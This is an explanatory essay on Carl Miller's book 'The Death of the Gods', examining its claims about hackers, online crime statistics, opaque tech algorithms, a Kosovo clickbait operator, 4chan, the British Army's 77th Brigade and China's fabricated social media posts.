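# Carl Miller's "The Death of the Gods: The New Global Power Grab" (2018)

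## The book and its argument about power

*The Death of the Gods: The New Global Power Grab* (2018) is a work of reportage by Carl Miller, a researcher at the London think tank Demos, about how digital technology is changing power. Miller argues that established powers such as newspapers, police forces and political parties are weakening, while technology companies, hackers and online crowds are growing stronger. He adds that the rules that restrained the old powers often do not work on the new ones. William Heinemann published the hardback in London on 23 August 2018, and Windmill Books published the paperback on 2 May 2019.

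Miller came to the subject from the study of war. He read history at Cambridge, took a master's in war studies at King's College London and stayed there to work on counter-terrorism. During the protests of 2011 and 2012, including those in Cairo's Tahrir Square, social media seemed to help people mobilise. Miller told Nominet, which runs Britain's .uk internet addresses, that he expected social media to give researchers huge and largely free datasets on how people behave (*Analysing the digital power struggle*). He moved to Demos and in 2012 co-founded its Centre for the Analysis of Social Media with the writer Jamie Bartlett. He was the centre's research director when he wrote the book, and Penguin's author page also lists him as a visiting research fellow at King's.

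Miller is not an engineer, and told Nominet that he is "hopeless at the technical stuff", so he writes the book as one of the many people for whom a phone might as well be a small black box of magic. Oikofuge's *Carl Miller*, a review on a personal blog, opens with that comparison from the book.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has four steps. First, digital technology changes who can do what to whom. Second, some older institutions lose power as a result. Third, power goes to people who have technical skill or who control a platform, meaning a company, such as Facebook or Google, whose online service others depend on to reach people, publish or trade. Fourth, the laws, professional standards and norms that restrained power fail to keep up.

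Miller's plainest example of a changed ability is the hacker, who understands a technical system well enough to change what it does, lawfully or otherwise. Blazej Kaucz, in his review *The Death of the Gods*, quotes Miller's description of a hacked device, which "isn't doing what the maker designed it to do" and instead does what the hacker wants. A hacker can read and alter procedures that most laptop owners never examine. Because so much of life now runs through such devices, hackers can use this skill to act on other people. Kaucz, a criminologist, gives the example of blackmail with stolen letters or pictures.

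In an article for the website UnHerd on the day the book came out, Miller (2018) gave examples of older institutions in decline. He named three failing retail chains (House of Fraser, BHS and Toys R Us), political parties under pressure from digital movements on the left and right, and the press. British press advertising revenue fell from $4.7 billion to about $2.6 billion between 2000 and 2014. The country also lost up to a third of its journalists, and 181 local newspapers closed. These figures are good evidence that the newspaper trade shrank. The shops are weaker evidence, since a chain can also fail through debt or bad management, and Miller does not separate those causes from online competition.

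Among the winners, hackers, whom Miller calls "a strange new kind of ruling class", gain power by understanding systems that other people built, while platform companies gain it by owning systems that everyone else has to use. Kaucz describes the overall change as a move from power based on the means of production to power based on the means of mediation, such as software and the devices that run it.

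Miller argues that technology with no central owner does not necessarily spread power evenly. One of his examples is blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in which many computers keep a shared record without a central authority. *Treating reality like a playground*, a 2018 review by the sociologist David Beer, quotes Miller's warning that a decentralised system "doesn't mean that power is decentralised", because only a small pool of people have the technical knowledge to take advantage of it. In *Can We Code Power Responsibly?*, a 2023 Carnegie Council podcast interview, Miller still held that power was concentrating and diluting at the same time. He contrasted the giants of Silicon Valley with Eliot Higgins, who went from arguing in a newspaper's comment pages to founding the investigative group Bellingcat.

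Miller writes that technology "weakens the very structures and institutions that determine where power sits", and with them "the rules for how power can be legitimately used" (p. 333, quoted in Kaucz).

Miller cares more about this failure of restraint than about who holds power. Power has always changed hands, and he does not think its previous holders were especially good. His UnHerd article acknowledges the press barons, bias and shoddy journalism that existed before the internet. The public loses when power passes from a newspaper owner who answered to libel law, editors and a professional code to a technology company that answers to nobody. Miller told Carnegie Council that he pictures power as a wild thing in a cage, with laws, norms and professional codes as the bars. When power changes hands or form, it slips between them. His examples were monopolies that do not fit monopoly law,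 information warfare without rules of engagement, and online election tactics that the rules forbid offline. He thinks these restraints must be shared, because very few people think they are the bad guys.

Miller gives two explanations for why the rules fail and does not clearly separate them. One is that lawmaking is too slow. While still writing the book, he told Speakers Corner in *'We Might Not Get To Choose Which Future We Live In'* (2017) that nobody could draft laws quickly enough, that politicians did not understand what was happening, and that law enforcement could not fight technology it did not understand. If speed is the whole problem, the law is only lagging behind technology, and faster, better-informed lawmaking would narrow the gap.

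The other explanation is competition. In the UnHerd article, a clickbait seller in Kosovo makes money partly because he ignores every rule of journalism. He does not check stories, and he takes them from others instead of paying someone to write them. Each standard that an honest newspaper keeps costs it money, and its rivals profit by dropping it. This explanation is the more troubling one because it means the gap can widen even if technology does not change.

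Miller also makes a stronger claim, that the digital revolution has done most damage to the institutions whose job is to control power, among them the police, regulators and the press. He gives examples of each in difficulty, but no measure that would rank the damage against that done to other institutions, such as department stores. His later remarks complicate the claim for governments. Members of Parliament used to ask him what they could do about a company the size of Facebook. He recalled to Carnegie Council that he told them companies are "nothing compared to a state", which has an army, courts and the power to tax. On that view, governments had the means to restrain the platforms all along and were slow to use them, which is a different failing from having lost power. The publisher is less careful, claiming in its description of the book that Facebook "has grown bigger than any state",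 which is true of the number of users but not of armies, courts or taxes.

### What counts as power

Early in the book Miller introduces several writers on power, and Kaucz names six of them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl is the most useful for testing Miller's cases. *Power Failure?* (Gedmin, 2014) gives Dahl's definition, which is that A has power over B insofar as A can make B do things that B "would not otherwise do".

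The other five asked different questions. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote about how a ruler wins and keeps a state. Thomas Hobbes, in a line that Gedmin quotes, saw "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" in all mankind. Karl Marx looked for power in the ownership of the means of production. Hannah Arendt found it in people acting together, and distinguished it sharply from violence. Miller told Carnegie Council that Michel Foucault tried to expose the hidden operations of power and language.

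Miller, at least by 2023, defined power more loosely than Dahl did, as the ability to shape the world and therefore our lives. That definition covers almost anything with large effects, including unintended ones. Beer considered this looseness a weakness of the book. He thought some of what Miller describes was closer to influence, manipulation or scamming than to power, and he found no clear sense of what power is and is not.

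Dahl's definition partly answers Beer. A criminal who locks a victim's files and collects a ransom has power over the victim, who would not otherwise have paid. The owner of an online page with a million readers is a harder case, since he has power over them only if they act differently because of what he shows them. Applying the definition requires saying who B is, what B did, and why B would not have done it anyway, which is usually the hardest part to show.

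### Moisés Naím and the end of power

Five years before Miller's book, Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan trade minister and former editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, also argued that the powerful were in trouble, in *The End of Power* (2013). In Gedmin's summary, Naím's thesis is that power has become easier to get but harder to use and keep, and that "micro players" can now challenge "mega players", or at least get in their way. One of Naím's examples is chess, which had 88 grandmasters in 1972 and about 1,200 when he wrote, and whose top players were losing more often than before.

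Miller puts digital technology at the centre of his account, while Naím gives it a smaller part. Naím points to three broad changes, all amplified by the internet: more people living longer lives, more people moving around the world, and rising expectations. He describes power decaying, whereas Miller, in the words of the publisher's blurb, shows "where it has gone". The difference matters most for large companies. In Naím's view, size no longer protects companies such as General Motors or IBM as it once did. Miller's platforms are enormous, and their size is a large part of his worry. His account of Google and Facebook is hard to reconcile with the idea that power is simply decaying.

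Gedmin's main objection to Naím was that established powers adapt. The governments of Russia, China and Iran were learning to use social media too, and he expected the end of power as we know it, but not of power itself. The same objection applies to Miller's title, but much less to his book, which describes something closer to a reshuffle in which some established powers keep their positions. Oikofuge points out that some of Miller's old "gods" use the internet to hold on to power and extend it. The British Army has a unit for information warfare. The BBC watches social media for breaking news, and caught the first signs of the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey that way. Old and new powers also support each other. Kaucz notes Miller's observation that American technology giants finance politicians.

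### The chapters and the reporting

Seven main chapters each take one field, followed by an interlude and an epilogue. Oikofuge gives their titles and contents:

- *People*: hacker culture, from a model railway club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s to the DEF CON conferences of today.
- *Crime*: the move of crime onto the internet, and police whose jurisdiction stops at the border.
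- *Business*: companies that offer free services in exchange for personal data, and the rise of cryptocurrencies.
- *Media*: the decline of local and investigative newspapers, the trade in clickbait, and amateurs who investigate from public posts and videos.
- *Politics*: targeted campaign advertising, protest movements that organise online, and volunteers in Taiwan who build software for public debate.
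- *Warfare*: the use of information to sway an audience, or to confuse it until it doubts what is true.
- *Technology*: the algorithms (defined steps that turn an input into an output) that decide what people see online, and the automated accounts that try to steer conversation.
- *Interlude*: the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software that hides who they are, and how much of what goes on there one can believe.
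- *Epilogue*: the close of the book.

Miller gathered much of this material in person. He told Carnegie Council that one cannot "simply Google an inquiry like this" and has to go where people are fighting over power. In 2017 he described to Speakers Corner his trips to Berlin, South Korea, Las Vegas and Silicon Valley, and his stay in an East London commune whose members wanted to change politics through technology. He had interviewed soldiers, spies, criminals, hackers and former presidents. He had also built an automated Twitter account and written messages that he hoped would spread. The book combines such encounters with history and published statistics.

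Reporting of this kind is good at showing that something exists and how it works. Meeting one man who lives off clickbait proves that such a living is possible, and a few hours with him can reveal how the money reaches him, which a table of advertising revenue would not. It can also surprise the reporter. Miller told Nominet that he had not expected to find "as many liberations" as cases of control, and a writer guided only by his fears might have missed them.

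The book is much less useful for showing how common these changes are or what caused them. Miller looked for places where power was changing hands, so it is unsurprising that he found change there. Visits to institutions where little had changed would have made a useful comparison. The people he met also had reasons to exaggerate, since a hacker may enjoy sounding dangerous and people at a company may enjoy making it sound important.

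Adding statistics only partly helps. The UnHerd article sets the fall in British press revenue beside the earnings of one man in Kosovo. Both figures may be accurate, and the advertising system Miller describes does connect them, but they do not show how much of the loss came from clickbait and how much from other causes, such as advertisers moving to search engines. Most of the book's examples also come from developed countries, as Kaucz observes, which is a narrow base for a book about a global power grab.

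## Hackers, online crime and a tech company's hidden algorithm

### From a model railway club to DEF CON

Miller traces hacking back to the Tech Model Railroad Club, a student society at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From the late 1950s, its members could use two computers, the TX-0 and the PDP-1. They could sit at the machines and run programs themselves, while people elsewhere had to hand punched cards to a technician and wait days for the result. Miller, who visited the club and described it again in an UnHerd article in December 2025, calls its members the first undergraduates in the world with such access.

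To these students, a "hack" was a feat of programming that showed skill and playfulness. They wrote one program that turned Arabic numerals into Roman ones, just because it was difficult, and another that ran the model railway's timetable. They did not set out to break the law, but they did not let rules stop them, and they learned to get past locks to reach the computer at night.

DEF CON, the yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, now draws tens of thousands of people, who pay about $500 at the door and do not have to give a name. Police officers walk the floor among them. Miller has watched people there take control of laptops with light and read secret instructions inside processor chips. One hacker explained to him how to make wind turbines explode. Miller became a victim when he took his credit cards out of a protective pouch to buy a bottle of water. When he got home, he found a dozen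 takeaway orders he had not placed.

In hackers' slang, to "own" a device is to control it in this way, even if someone else bought it. Miller describes the moment of success with some excitement: "You have reached out and changed the world" (p. 23, quoted in Kaucz). His phrase about a ruling class follows from this power, since the few who can take over a device can do things to other people who cannot do the same to them.

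That imbalance is real, but a ruling class also needs a common purpose, and hackers do not have one. Oikofuge notes that the book describes a struggle between "black hats", who hack for criminal ends, and "white hats", who hack against them. At DEF CON in 2025 Miller heard Alex Holden, a Ukrainian hacker who had fought for years against Killnet, a Russian criminal group that sometimes works for the Russian state. Holden identified its leader, broke into a drug market it relied on and caused the group to disband. He had power in Dahl's sense, since Killnet would not otherwise have stopped, but his power was over other hackers. Many of the tricks shown at DEF CON give hackers less power than Holden had. Someone who can send a lift to an unlisted floor controls the lift, but has power over people only if this changes what they do.

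Some hackers became a kind of ruler by founding companies. In Miller's account, the centre of hacking had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area by the 1980s and become more commercial, and it later produced the world's richest men and largest companies. Facebook's address was 1 Hacker Way. But the power of such a company's founder comes from its customers, staff and property, and does not depend on his ability to program.

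The skill may also become less scarce. At DEF CON in 2025, Miller saw a team collect $4 million in a contest to train AI to find software flaws. DARPA, the American military research agency, had planted flaws for the AI systems to find without human help. The systems found those, as well as real flaws that nobody had noticed in code that millions of people use. Miller thinks such tools may well help defenders more than attackers. Either way, some of the power hackers got from their rare knowledge will pass to whoever owns the best models or can pay to run them.

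### Ready-made ransomware and the police raid

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals sell it ready-made, and Beer was struck by how little technical knowledge an attacker needs. Miller calls it "off-the-shelf, point-and-click, drop-down-menu, on-demand cybercrime", and there is a help button for customers who get stuck.

This trade does not fit well with the idea of hackers as rulers. The buyer may understand computers no better than his victim does, yet he can still force the victim to pay. The power still comes from the technical knowledge of whoever wrote the software, but that person sells the software like an ordinary business product, so anyone with money and few scruples can use it.

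The same person can also change sides. New Statesman (2025) reports that Marcus Hutchins wrote password-stealing software in his bedroom in Devon at 14, and that criminals later used it in serious financial crimes. At 22, as a security researcher, he accidentally found the "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had disrupted British hospitals. Days after he was celebrated for this at DEF CON, the FBI arrested him for his teenage work.

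Hutchins had travelled to the United States, where the FBI could reach him. Offenders who stay in their own country are often much safer. In *Cyber-crime*, a talk he gave after the book came out, Miller (2019) said that online crime crosses borders easily but law enforcement does not. The victim, the suspect and the evidence may all be in different countries. A British officer cannot make an arrest abroad and has to ask the local police to act, which takes time even when they are willing. Miller said the risk was "basically nil" for an offender in a country that will not cooperate.

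The book's cybercrime raid, which the publisher's description places in "British suburbia", shows that police can still use a very old form of power against hackers. A raid works because the suspect lives where the officers have authority, and hacking skill is little help to someone whose address the police know. But the raid is a poor guide to online crime in general, since a reporter can only join the raids that police are able to carry out.

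Miller's later work suggests that borders matter less when other governments are willing to help. *The Criminal Internet*, a page on his website, describes a four-year investigation of dark-web sites that offered murder for hire. Hackers broke into the network, Miller's team traced the people who had ordered killings, and police forces in several countries worked with the FBI. According to the page, this led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions. The result depended on both the hackers' information and the police's power to arrest.

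### Does more crime happen online than offline?

The publisher made a much larger claim, that "more crime now happens online than offline", in its descriptions of the 2018 hardback (NetGalley, 2018) and the paperback. Neither description gives a country or a source. But Oikofuge's summary of the Crime chapter gives about 4 million cybercrimes and 7 million conventional crimes in England and Wales, which would make the claim false.

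The best check is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask people about crimes they have suffered in the past year, including those they never reported. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the results, separates two offences that people often call cybercrime. Fraud means deceiving someone for gain, whether online, by telephone or in person. Computer misuse means hacking or using malicious software such as viruses. The survey has included questions on both only since October 2015.

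| Survey year | Fraud | Computer misuse | All other crime in the headline count | Fraud and computer misuse as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2016 | 3.8 million | 2.0 million | 6.3 million | 48% |
| To March 2018 | 3.2 million | 1.2 million | 6.0 million | 43% |
| To June 2026 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 4.4 million | 55% |

In the first of these years, the ONS classed 1.9 million of the frauds as cyber-related. Adding the 2.0 million computer misuse offences gives 3.9 million, which is probably where the book's 4 million comes from. The 7 million is a little high for that year but close to the previous year's 6.8 million. By these figures, about a third of crime happened online.

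The jacket's claim was no better supported when the book came out. WiredGov's *ONS Crime Stats* (2018), published a month earlier, reported the figures for the year to March 2018. Even if every fraud that year had been online, online crime would have been only 43% of the total. ONS thought "over half" of the frauds were cyber-related, which puts the true share nearer 30%.

The claim may have come closer to the truth since then. In the latest ONS figures, released in October 2026, fraud and computer misuse together outnumber all the other crimes in the headline count. ONS does not divide the new fraud figure into online and offline, but about nine frauds in ten would have to be online for the jacket to be right. An earlier ONS bulletin, for the year to March 2025, does not show whether the share is that high. The victim and the offender had no contact in 79% of frauds, and where they did,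 it began with a telephone call more often than online. The survey also leaves out crimes against businesses, so it misses ransomware attacks on companies as well as shoplifting.

Oikofuge takes the chapter to mean that crime had not fallen since 1995, as the government said it had, but "had just moved on-line". The survey cannot show that. When ONS published the first estimates, its statistician John Flatley warned against concluding that crime had doubled, because nobody had asked about these offences before. The fall in theft is also too large to be explained by a move online. Thefts fell from 11.6 million in 1995 to 3.7 million in the year to March 2016, a drop of 7.9 million, while all fraud and computer misuse in 2016 came to 5.8 million. Some thieves may well have turned to fraud, but most of the fall must have other causes.

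The trend since 2017 fits poorly with Miller's view of hackers. Fraud, which depends more on deceiving people than on understanding machines, has risen by 34%, while computer misuse, the offence that covers hacking, has fallen by 54%. Fraud and hacking overlap, since a fraudster may use bank details that a hacker stole. In 28% of hacking incidents in the year to March 2025, the offender got into a customer database held by a company or other organisation, so the victim could not have prevented it by being careful.

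### The engineer and his algorithm

In August 2018, the *Times Literary Supplement* published *God is in the machine*, an extract from the book. In it, Miller describes a secret meeting with an employee of one of the tech giants. The man had been an academic until he joined a friend's small company, which the tech giant later bought. He now earned a fortune designing algorithms that were central to the giant's business, and he had signed legal documents that forbade him to talk about them.

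He talked because he felt guilty. "It's power without responsibility," he told Miller, according to the Sri Lankan Daily News, which reprinted part of the extract. He meant real power over people's daily lives, "material and cultural and financial". He expected to lose his job and never work in technology again if his employer found out.

Then he showed Miller the algorithm, which sorted the important from the irrelevant. It was a white screen of short instructions in boxes with labels such as "In [3]", and Miller found it "totally underwhelming". Such labels are typical of a notebook, a tool programmers use to try out code one step at a time, so Miller may have seen a working draft rather than the version the company ran for the public.

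To explain what was new about it, Miller describes the Greek mathematician Eratosthenes's method for finding prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves. To find the primes up to 30, you write out the numbers, cross out 1, and then cross out all multiples of 2, 3 and 5 except 2, 3 and 5 themselves. This leaves 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. It is easy to explain why this "sieve" removed any number. For example, it removed 21 because 21 is a multiple of 3.

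The engineer could not give that sort of answer about his own work. He knew what data he had put in, what problem he wanted to solve and what came out, but after more than an hour of explaining, he admitted that "it's hard to know what is actually driving the outputs" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Mathematical Recipes Revealed*, 2018). He had fed in a huge amount of data because he could at the tech giant, and because everyone did.

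Large amounts of data cause this trouble because the program usually forms its own rule for ranking items. The programmer chooses a goal, such as predicting which posts people will open, and supplies records of what people did in the past. The program then adjusts the weight of each input until its predictions fit the records. If there were only two inputs, say a post's age and how often people have shared it, anyone could compare the weights and see which matters more. Comparing thousands is harder because many inputs overlap. A person's town, job and model of phone all give some clue to income, so the program can rely on any of them and produce almost the same ranking. In a short piece on IAI, a website about ideas, Miller says such algorithms became possible because memory grew cheaper and computing power and data became more plentiful.

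Readers cannot check who the engineer was, which company employed him or whether his algorithm affected people as much as he believed. He made at least one mistake, describing Google's original algorithm as a popularity study that ranked pages higher when people clicked on them more. It ranked pages mainly by the links from other pages. He may have been simplifying for a visitor, but the error is a reason not to take the rest on trust. His general point, that designers often cannot trace a particular result, is sounder because computer scientists openly say the same.

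The engineer had more technical knowledge than almost any hacker in the book, but very little power. His employer chose the goal, owned the data and could replace him. Until that meeting, it had also made him keep quiet when he would rather have spoken, which is power by Dahl's definition. His complaint about responsibility therefore applies better to the company than to himself. A company that cannot explain a particular ranking can still change an input to see what happens, or switch the system off.

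### Free services and blockchains

The Business chapter explains how such companies make money, largely through advertising, from the data they collect in return for free services. Oikofuge notes Miller's point that this business model bypasses many laws written to protect customers from companies that sold or published things. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their knowledge, had recently shown how large the problem was.

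For many users, giving a company data in return for a free service is an ordinary trade. The company's power is easier to see where leaving is expensive. A small shop that finds most of its customers through Facebook has to change how it advertises when Facebook changes what people see, even if the owner was content with the old way. Facebook can exert this power without any hacking.

Blockchains seemed to offer a way to avoid relying on a company in the middle, and Oikofuge saw a "promise of decentralization" in the chapter. But Miller warns that power may still gather among the few people with technical knowledge. According to Beer, Miller concludes that everything depends on the technology's "architecture", meaning how its makers design it.

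Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, was already a good example. Computers on its network compete to add the next group of transactions to the record, and those with more computing power win more often. Anyone may join, but a person with one laptop has almost no chance of winning. *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment* (Downes, 2016) summarised a complaint by Mike Hearn, a programmer who had worked on Bitcoin's software. Hearn said that a handful of men who controlled over 95% of this computing power had sat together on one conference stage, and that they had reasons to stop the network from growing. He was not neutral, since he had backed a rival version of the software. But if he was right about the 95%, Miller's warning holds for a different reason from the one he gives, because Hearn understood Bitcoin as well as almost anyone and still lost the argument to people who owned more machines.

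## A clickbait seller, online crowds and the British Army's information unit

### How Burim made his money

In June 2017 a 24-year-old computer science graduate met Miller at a café in Pristina, Kosovo, and explained how he made a living from clickbait. Miller calls him Burim, a pseudonym. Burim had worked in IT and advertising before he started the business in January 2016. The fullest account of the interview is in the Government of Canada's *Fake for profit*.

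Burim needed an audience first, and he usually bought one. He owned about a dozen Facebook pages on subjects such as tiny houses, dieting and abandoned places. A man in Albania had posted genuine religious material until his page had 100,000 likes, and then sold it to Burim for 2,000 euros, or 2 cents a like. A Facebook page keeps its followers when it is sold, so people who had signed up for religion now got Burim's stories. Burim had built only one large page himself. He spent 20,000 euros on Facebook advertising to reach just over 100,000 members, about ten times as much per member.

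He tested each new page by posting a few stories and waiting three or four hours to see how many people clicked. If too few did, he sold the page quickly and put the money into another. He looked for readers who were "digitally illiterate", preferably Americans aged 30 or older, and avoided pages whose followers were young or knew a lot about technology.

Burim's seven employees looked for stories that people were already sharing widely, mostly on his competitors' pages, and copied them rather than writing their own. Burim compared the trade to a washing machine, because each copy changed a story slightly and eventually nobody could tell where it came from. Gory stories did best, and his readers had little interest in politics. He told Miller, "I just care about traffic," and said he did not normally read the stories himself.

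A click took the reader from Facebook to one of about a dozen websites that looked like crude online newspapers. Burim made his money there through programmatic advertising, in which software buys advertising space to reach a chosen kind of person. When a reader opens a page, an exchange offers the space to advertisers, whose software bids according to who the reader seems to be, and the winning advertisement appears at once. A company can therefore reach a local newspaper's reader on Burim's site without buying space in the newspaper. Most of his income came through Google AdSense, which paid him when readers clicked on the advertisements.

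In his account for the BBC, Miller put this income at about 600 euros a day. If a dozen pages earned equally, each brought in 50 euros a day, enough to recover a purchase price of 2,000 euros in 40 days. The page that Burim built himself would have taken 400 days. Wages would lengthen these times. If each employee cost him 20 euros a day, a bought page would take about 52 days. The Canadian paper gives a wider range of income, from 400 to several thousand euros a day, so a good page may have paid for itself in a week or two.

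### Burim and the newspapers

Miller sets this business beside British press advertising, which lost $2.1 billion a year, or 45%, between 2000 and 2014. He adds that in 2016 people working in public relations outnumbered journalists for the first time. The famous titles survived, but he saw "a bloodbath" among the less famous ones.

Burim cannot have caused that fall, because he started two years after those figures end. His trade was also too small. He thought 200 or 300 people did similar work in Kosovo, Macedonia and Albania. Even if 300 people had each earned 600 euros every day, they would have made about 66 million euros a year, less than 4% of what the British press had lost. They were also mainly trying to reach American readers.

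The case better supports Miller's narrower point about competition, because Burim followed none of a newspaper's costly standards but could still sell space through the same advertising system.

It is less clear whether Burim had power. He got readers to click on things they would not otherwise have seen, which is a very small change in behaviour. One of his stories offered a peanut butter test for Alzheimer's disease, and a reader who trusted it might have put off seeing a doctor, but nobody followed his readers to find out. Facebook's power over Burim is much easier to show. It had closed some of his groups and was trying to reduce the spread of clickbait, and he kept changing his websites' addresses to avoid detection. As he and Miller finished talking, an advertisement for Facebook appeared on one of those websites, which Burim found very funny. Facebook was paying him while trying to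 put him out of business, because its advertisement had been targeted at the reader regardless of the site.

Another Kosovo Albanian claimed to earn far more than Burim. Prishtina Insight's *Fake News Dealers in Kosovo* reports that he told the television programme *Jeta ne Kosove* he made up to $60,000 a month from false stories, some of them written to order. He was anonymous and had reason to exaggerate. But a seller who takes orders depends less on advertising than Burim did, so he has less to fear from Google.

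Burim expected a few large operators to take over the trade, and *Fake for profit* predicted that the copying would become automatic, which it has, at least for political material. Hoxha (2026), in *The Dead Don't Click Back*, describes the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin posts within three to twelve minutes after they appear on the messaging service Telegram. The network's texts may also end up in the training data of AI chatbots. Around Kosovo's local elections in October 2025, the reporting network BIRN counted more than 350 articles with disinformation from Kremlin-controlled outlets in two months. Cutting off advertising income like Burim's would not stop a network that works for a government, because it does not need that income.

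Reactions still bring in money. In March 2026 a Facebook post quoted Enver Maloku, a respected Kosovo journalist who had been dead for 27 years, praising the current government. Hoxha argues that such a post does not have to fool anyone, since an angry share spreads it as well as an admiring one and Facebook can sell advertising around both. A fake can therefore be useful even when most people recognise it. Hoxha does not show who made this one or what they earned. He suspects Kremlin-aligned actors, which seems odd given that the post praised Kosovo's own government.

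### From 4chan to the armed forces

Burim found out what people would click on and gave them more of it. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board that a teenager called Chris Poole started in 2003, learned to fake popularity. In an essay for the London law firm Carter-Ruck, Miller traces modern "fake news" to them. They resented the companies and ordinary users moving into what they saw as their internet, and decided to invade the mainstream in return. They studied academic work on persuasion and the spread of ideas, experimented together, and called the result attention hacking.

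Their best-known success was in an online poll by *Time* magazine to find the world's 100 most influential people. 4chan users passed round a program that voted automatically, and Poole came first. They also used fake accounts to make hashtags look popular, built copies of real websites and pushed company sites off the first page of search results. These tricks all work in a similar way, because websites count votes, posts or links to decide what to show. Someone who can easily fake the count can choose what everyone else sees.

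Political consultants and advertising agencies took up such methods, Miller writes, and other businesses sold automated accounts and software for manipulating search results. Armed forces followed. In 2014 a memo called *Warfare in the Information Age* circulated in the British military, arguing that information could make up for shrinking numbers of people and "platforms", the military word for ships, aircraft and vehicles. The army's new doctrine, Integrated Action, aimed partly "to change attitudes and behaviour in our favour".

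4chan clearly resembles the armies, but Miller gives little evidence that the armies learned from it. Governments used propaganda long before the internet, and one of his own examples is a NATO doctrine on information operations from 2009. In 2008 a journalist was already describing commentators who pushed the Chinese Communist Party's views in chat rooms and web forums. 4chan may have shown that bored teenagers could do such things for almost nothing, which is interesting in itself.

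### The 77th Brigade

The British Army created its 77th Brigade in 2015. Newspapers wrote of "social media warriors" and a force of about 1,500, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2015). The brigade turned out much smaller, with 182 regular soldiers and 266 reservists in December 2016 and about 470 people in all by May 2018, according to Open Rights Group's *77th Brigade*.

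Miller visited the British Army's information unit at its base in Berkshire in 2017. He distinguishes between open messages, which carry the army's name or at least do not hide it, and covert ones, which conceal who sent them. A video in which a British officer explains a mission to local people would be open, while a post by the same officer under an invented local name would be covert. According to Oikofuge's summary, the book also describes a more aggressive approach, in which the attacker aims to "deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive" by spreading conflicting versions of events.

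Miller said he saw no evidence of the brigade doing covert work. He was right to be careful, since a visitor sees only what the army chooses to show him, and covert work is what it would be least likely to show.

In 2020 the armed forces minister, James Heappey, confirmed that the brigade was supporting the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit during the coronavirus pandemic, as Declassified UK reported. The government had set up the unit in 2018 to find and rebut false information. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth*, an investigation that included testimony from a whistleblower in the brigade. He said soldiers had analysed what the British public thought of the government's handling of the pandemic, although senior generals had denied that they monitored people in the UK.

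This testimony comes from one man, through a group that campaigns against surveillance, but documents support part of it. Big Brother Watch's *RELEASED* (2023) presents daily reports that the brigade wrote for the Cabinet Office. The reports were supposedly about hostile foreign propaganda, but in them soldiers also tracked what MPs and mainstream newspapers were saying. The group asked for months of these reports, but only a handful seem to have survived.

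The government told Parliament that the Counter Disinformation Unit, a civilian team that the brigade also helped, "does not monitor individuals", though it might collect names along with public posts (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). This does not settle what the soldiers did. Law Gazette reported that the various units had flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge who was unlikely to be mistaken for a foreign agent.

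This fits Miller's larger worry about restraint well. The army had built the brigade to influence audiences abroad, and within five years it was studying the public at home. That doesn't contradict what he said about covert messages, because reading people's posts is different from deceiving them. In December 2022 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the government refused to let it oversee units such as the Counter Disinformation Unit.

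### Cheap attacks and authoritarian states

Miller argues that in information warfare attack takes less effort than defence, and that authoritarian states gain more from it than democracies do. Anyone can invent a story in a minute, while a journalist may need a day to disprove it. An authoritarian government can post on foreign websites while blocking them at home, and it has no free press to expose what it does.

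The first claim is true of sending messages, but changing minds is harder. The Carter-Ruck essay compares the cost of fake news with that of a tank or a missile, and fake news is certainly cheaper. But an army can usually see what its missile hit, while the effect of fake news is harder to see. Even Burim, who wanted only clicks, had to get rid of pages that did not work.

For the second claim, the essay cites a survey of 65 countries by Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights. The survey found paid pro-government commentators in 30 of them, political bots in 20 and misleading news during elections in 16. These figures are evidence that the methods are common, but not of who gains most from them. The essay's own examples include Mexico and the Philippines, which hold competitive elections.

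China is the essay's largest example. Miller writes that it employs two million people to write 448 million social media posts. The 448 million figure comes from King, Pan and Roberts's *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), which mentions the two million only as a long-standing suspicion. Academics had guessed 250,000 to 300,000 people. Nearly all the writers the researchers identified were government employees, and there was no sign that they were paid extra for the posts.

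The 448 million is an estimate for 2013. It began with leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. Officials there had sent in copies of their posts to show that they had done their work. The researchers found 43,757 such posts over two years, of which 30,215 fell within a single 365-day period, and scaled them up to the whole country:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
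|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 suspected accounts ÷ 202 leaked accounts | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 people × 62% online) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi, the surrounding province | 0.531 × 20.05 million internet users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million internet users | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million internet users | 448 million |

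The figure of 448 million posts for China is much less exact than it looks. The calculation assumes that officials elsewhere posted as much as those in Zhanggong. It also uses two different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi, 20.05 million in the third step and 14.68 million in the fourth. Using the same number in both gives about 328 million posts, which is still an enormous operation.

The evidence about what officials wrote is stronger. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with the government's critics. Posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in western China, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 one afternoon pointing out popular posts about the violence. By 8:00 it was reporting hundreds of new posts about local economic development and other cheerful subjects. King and colleagues infer that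 the aim was to distract people from anything that might lead them to protest, and Miller reports this correctly.

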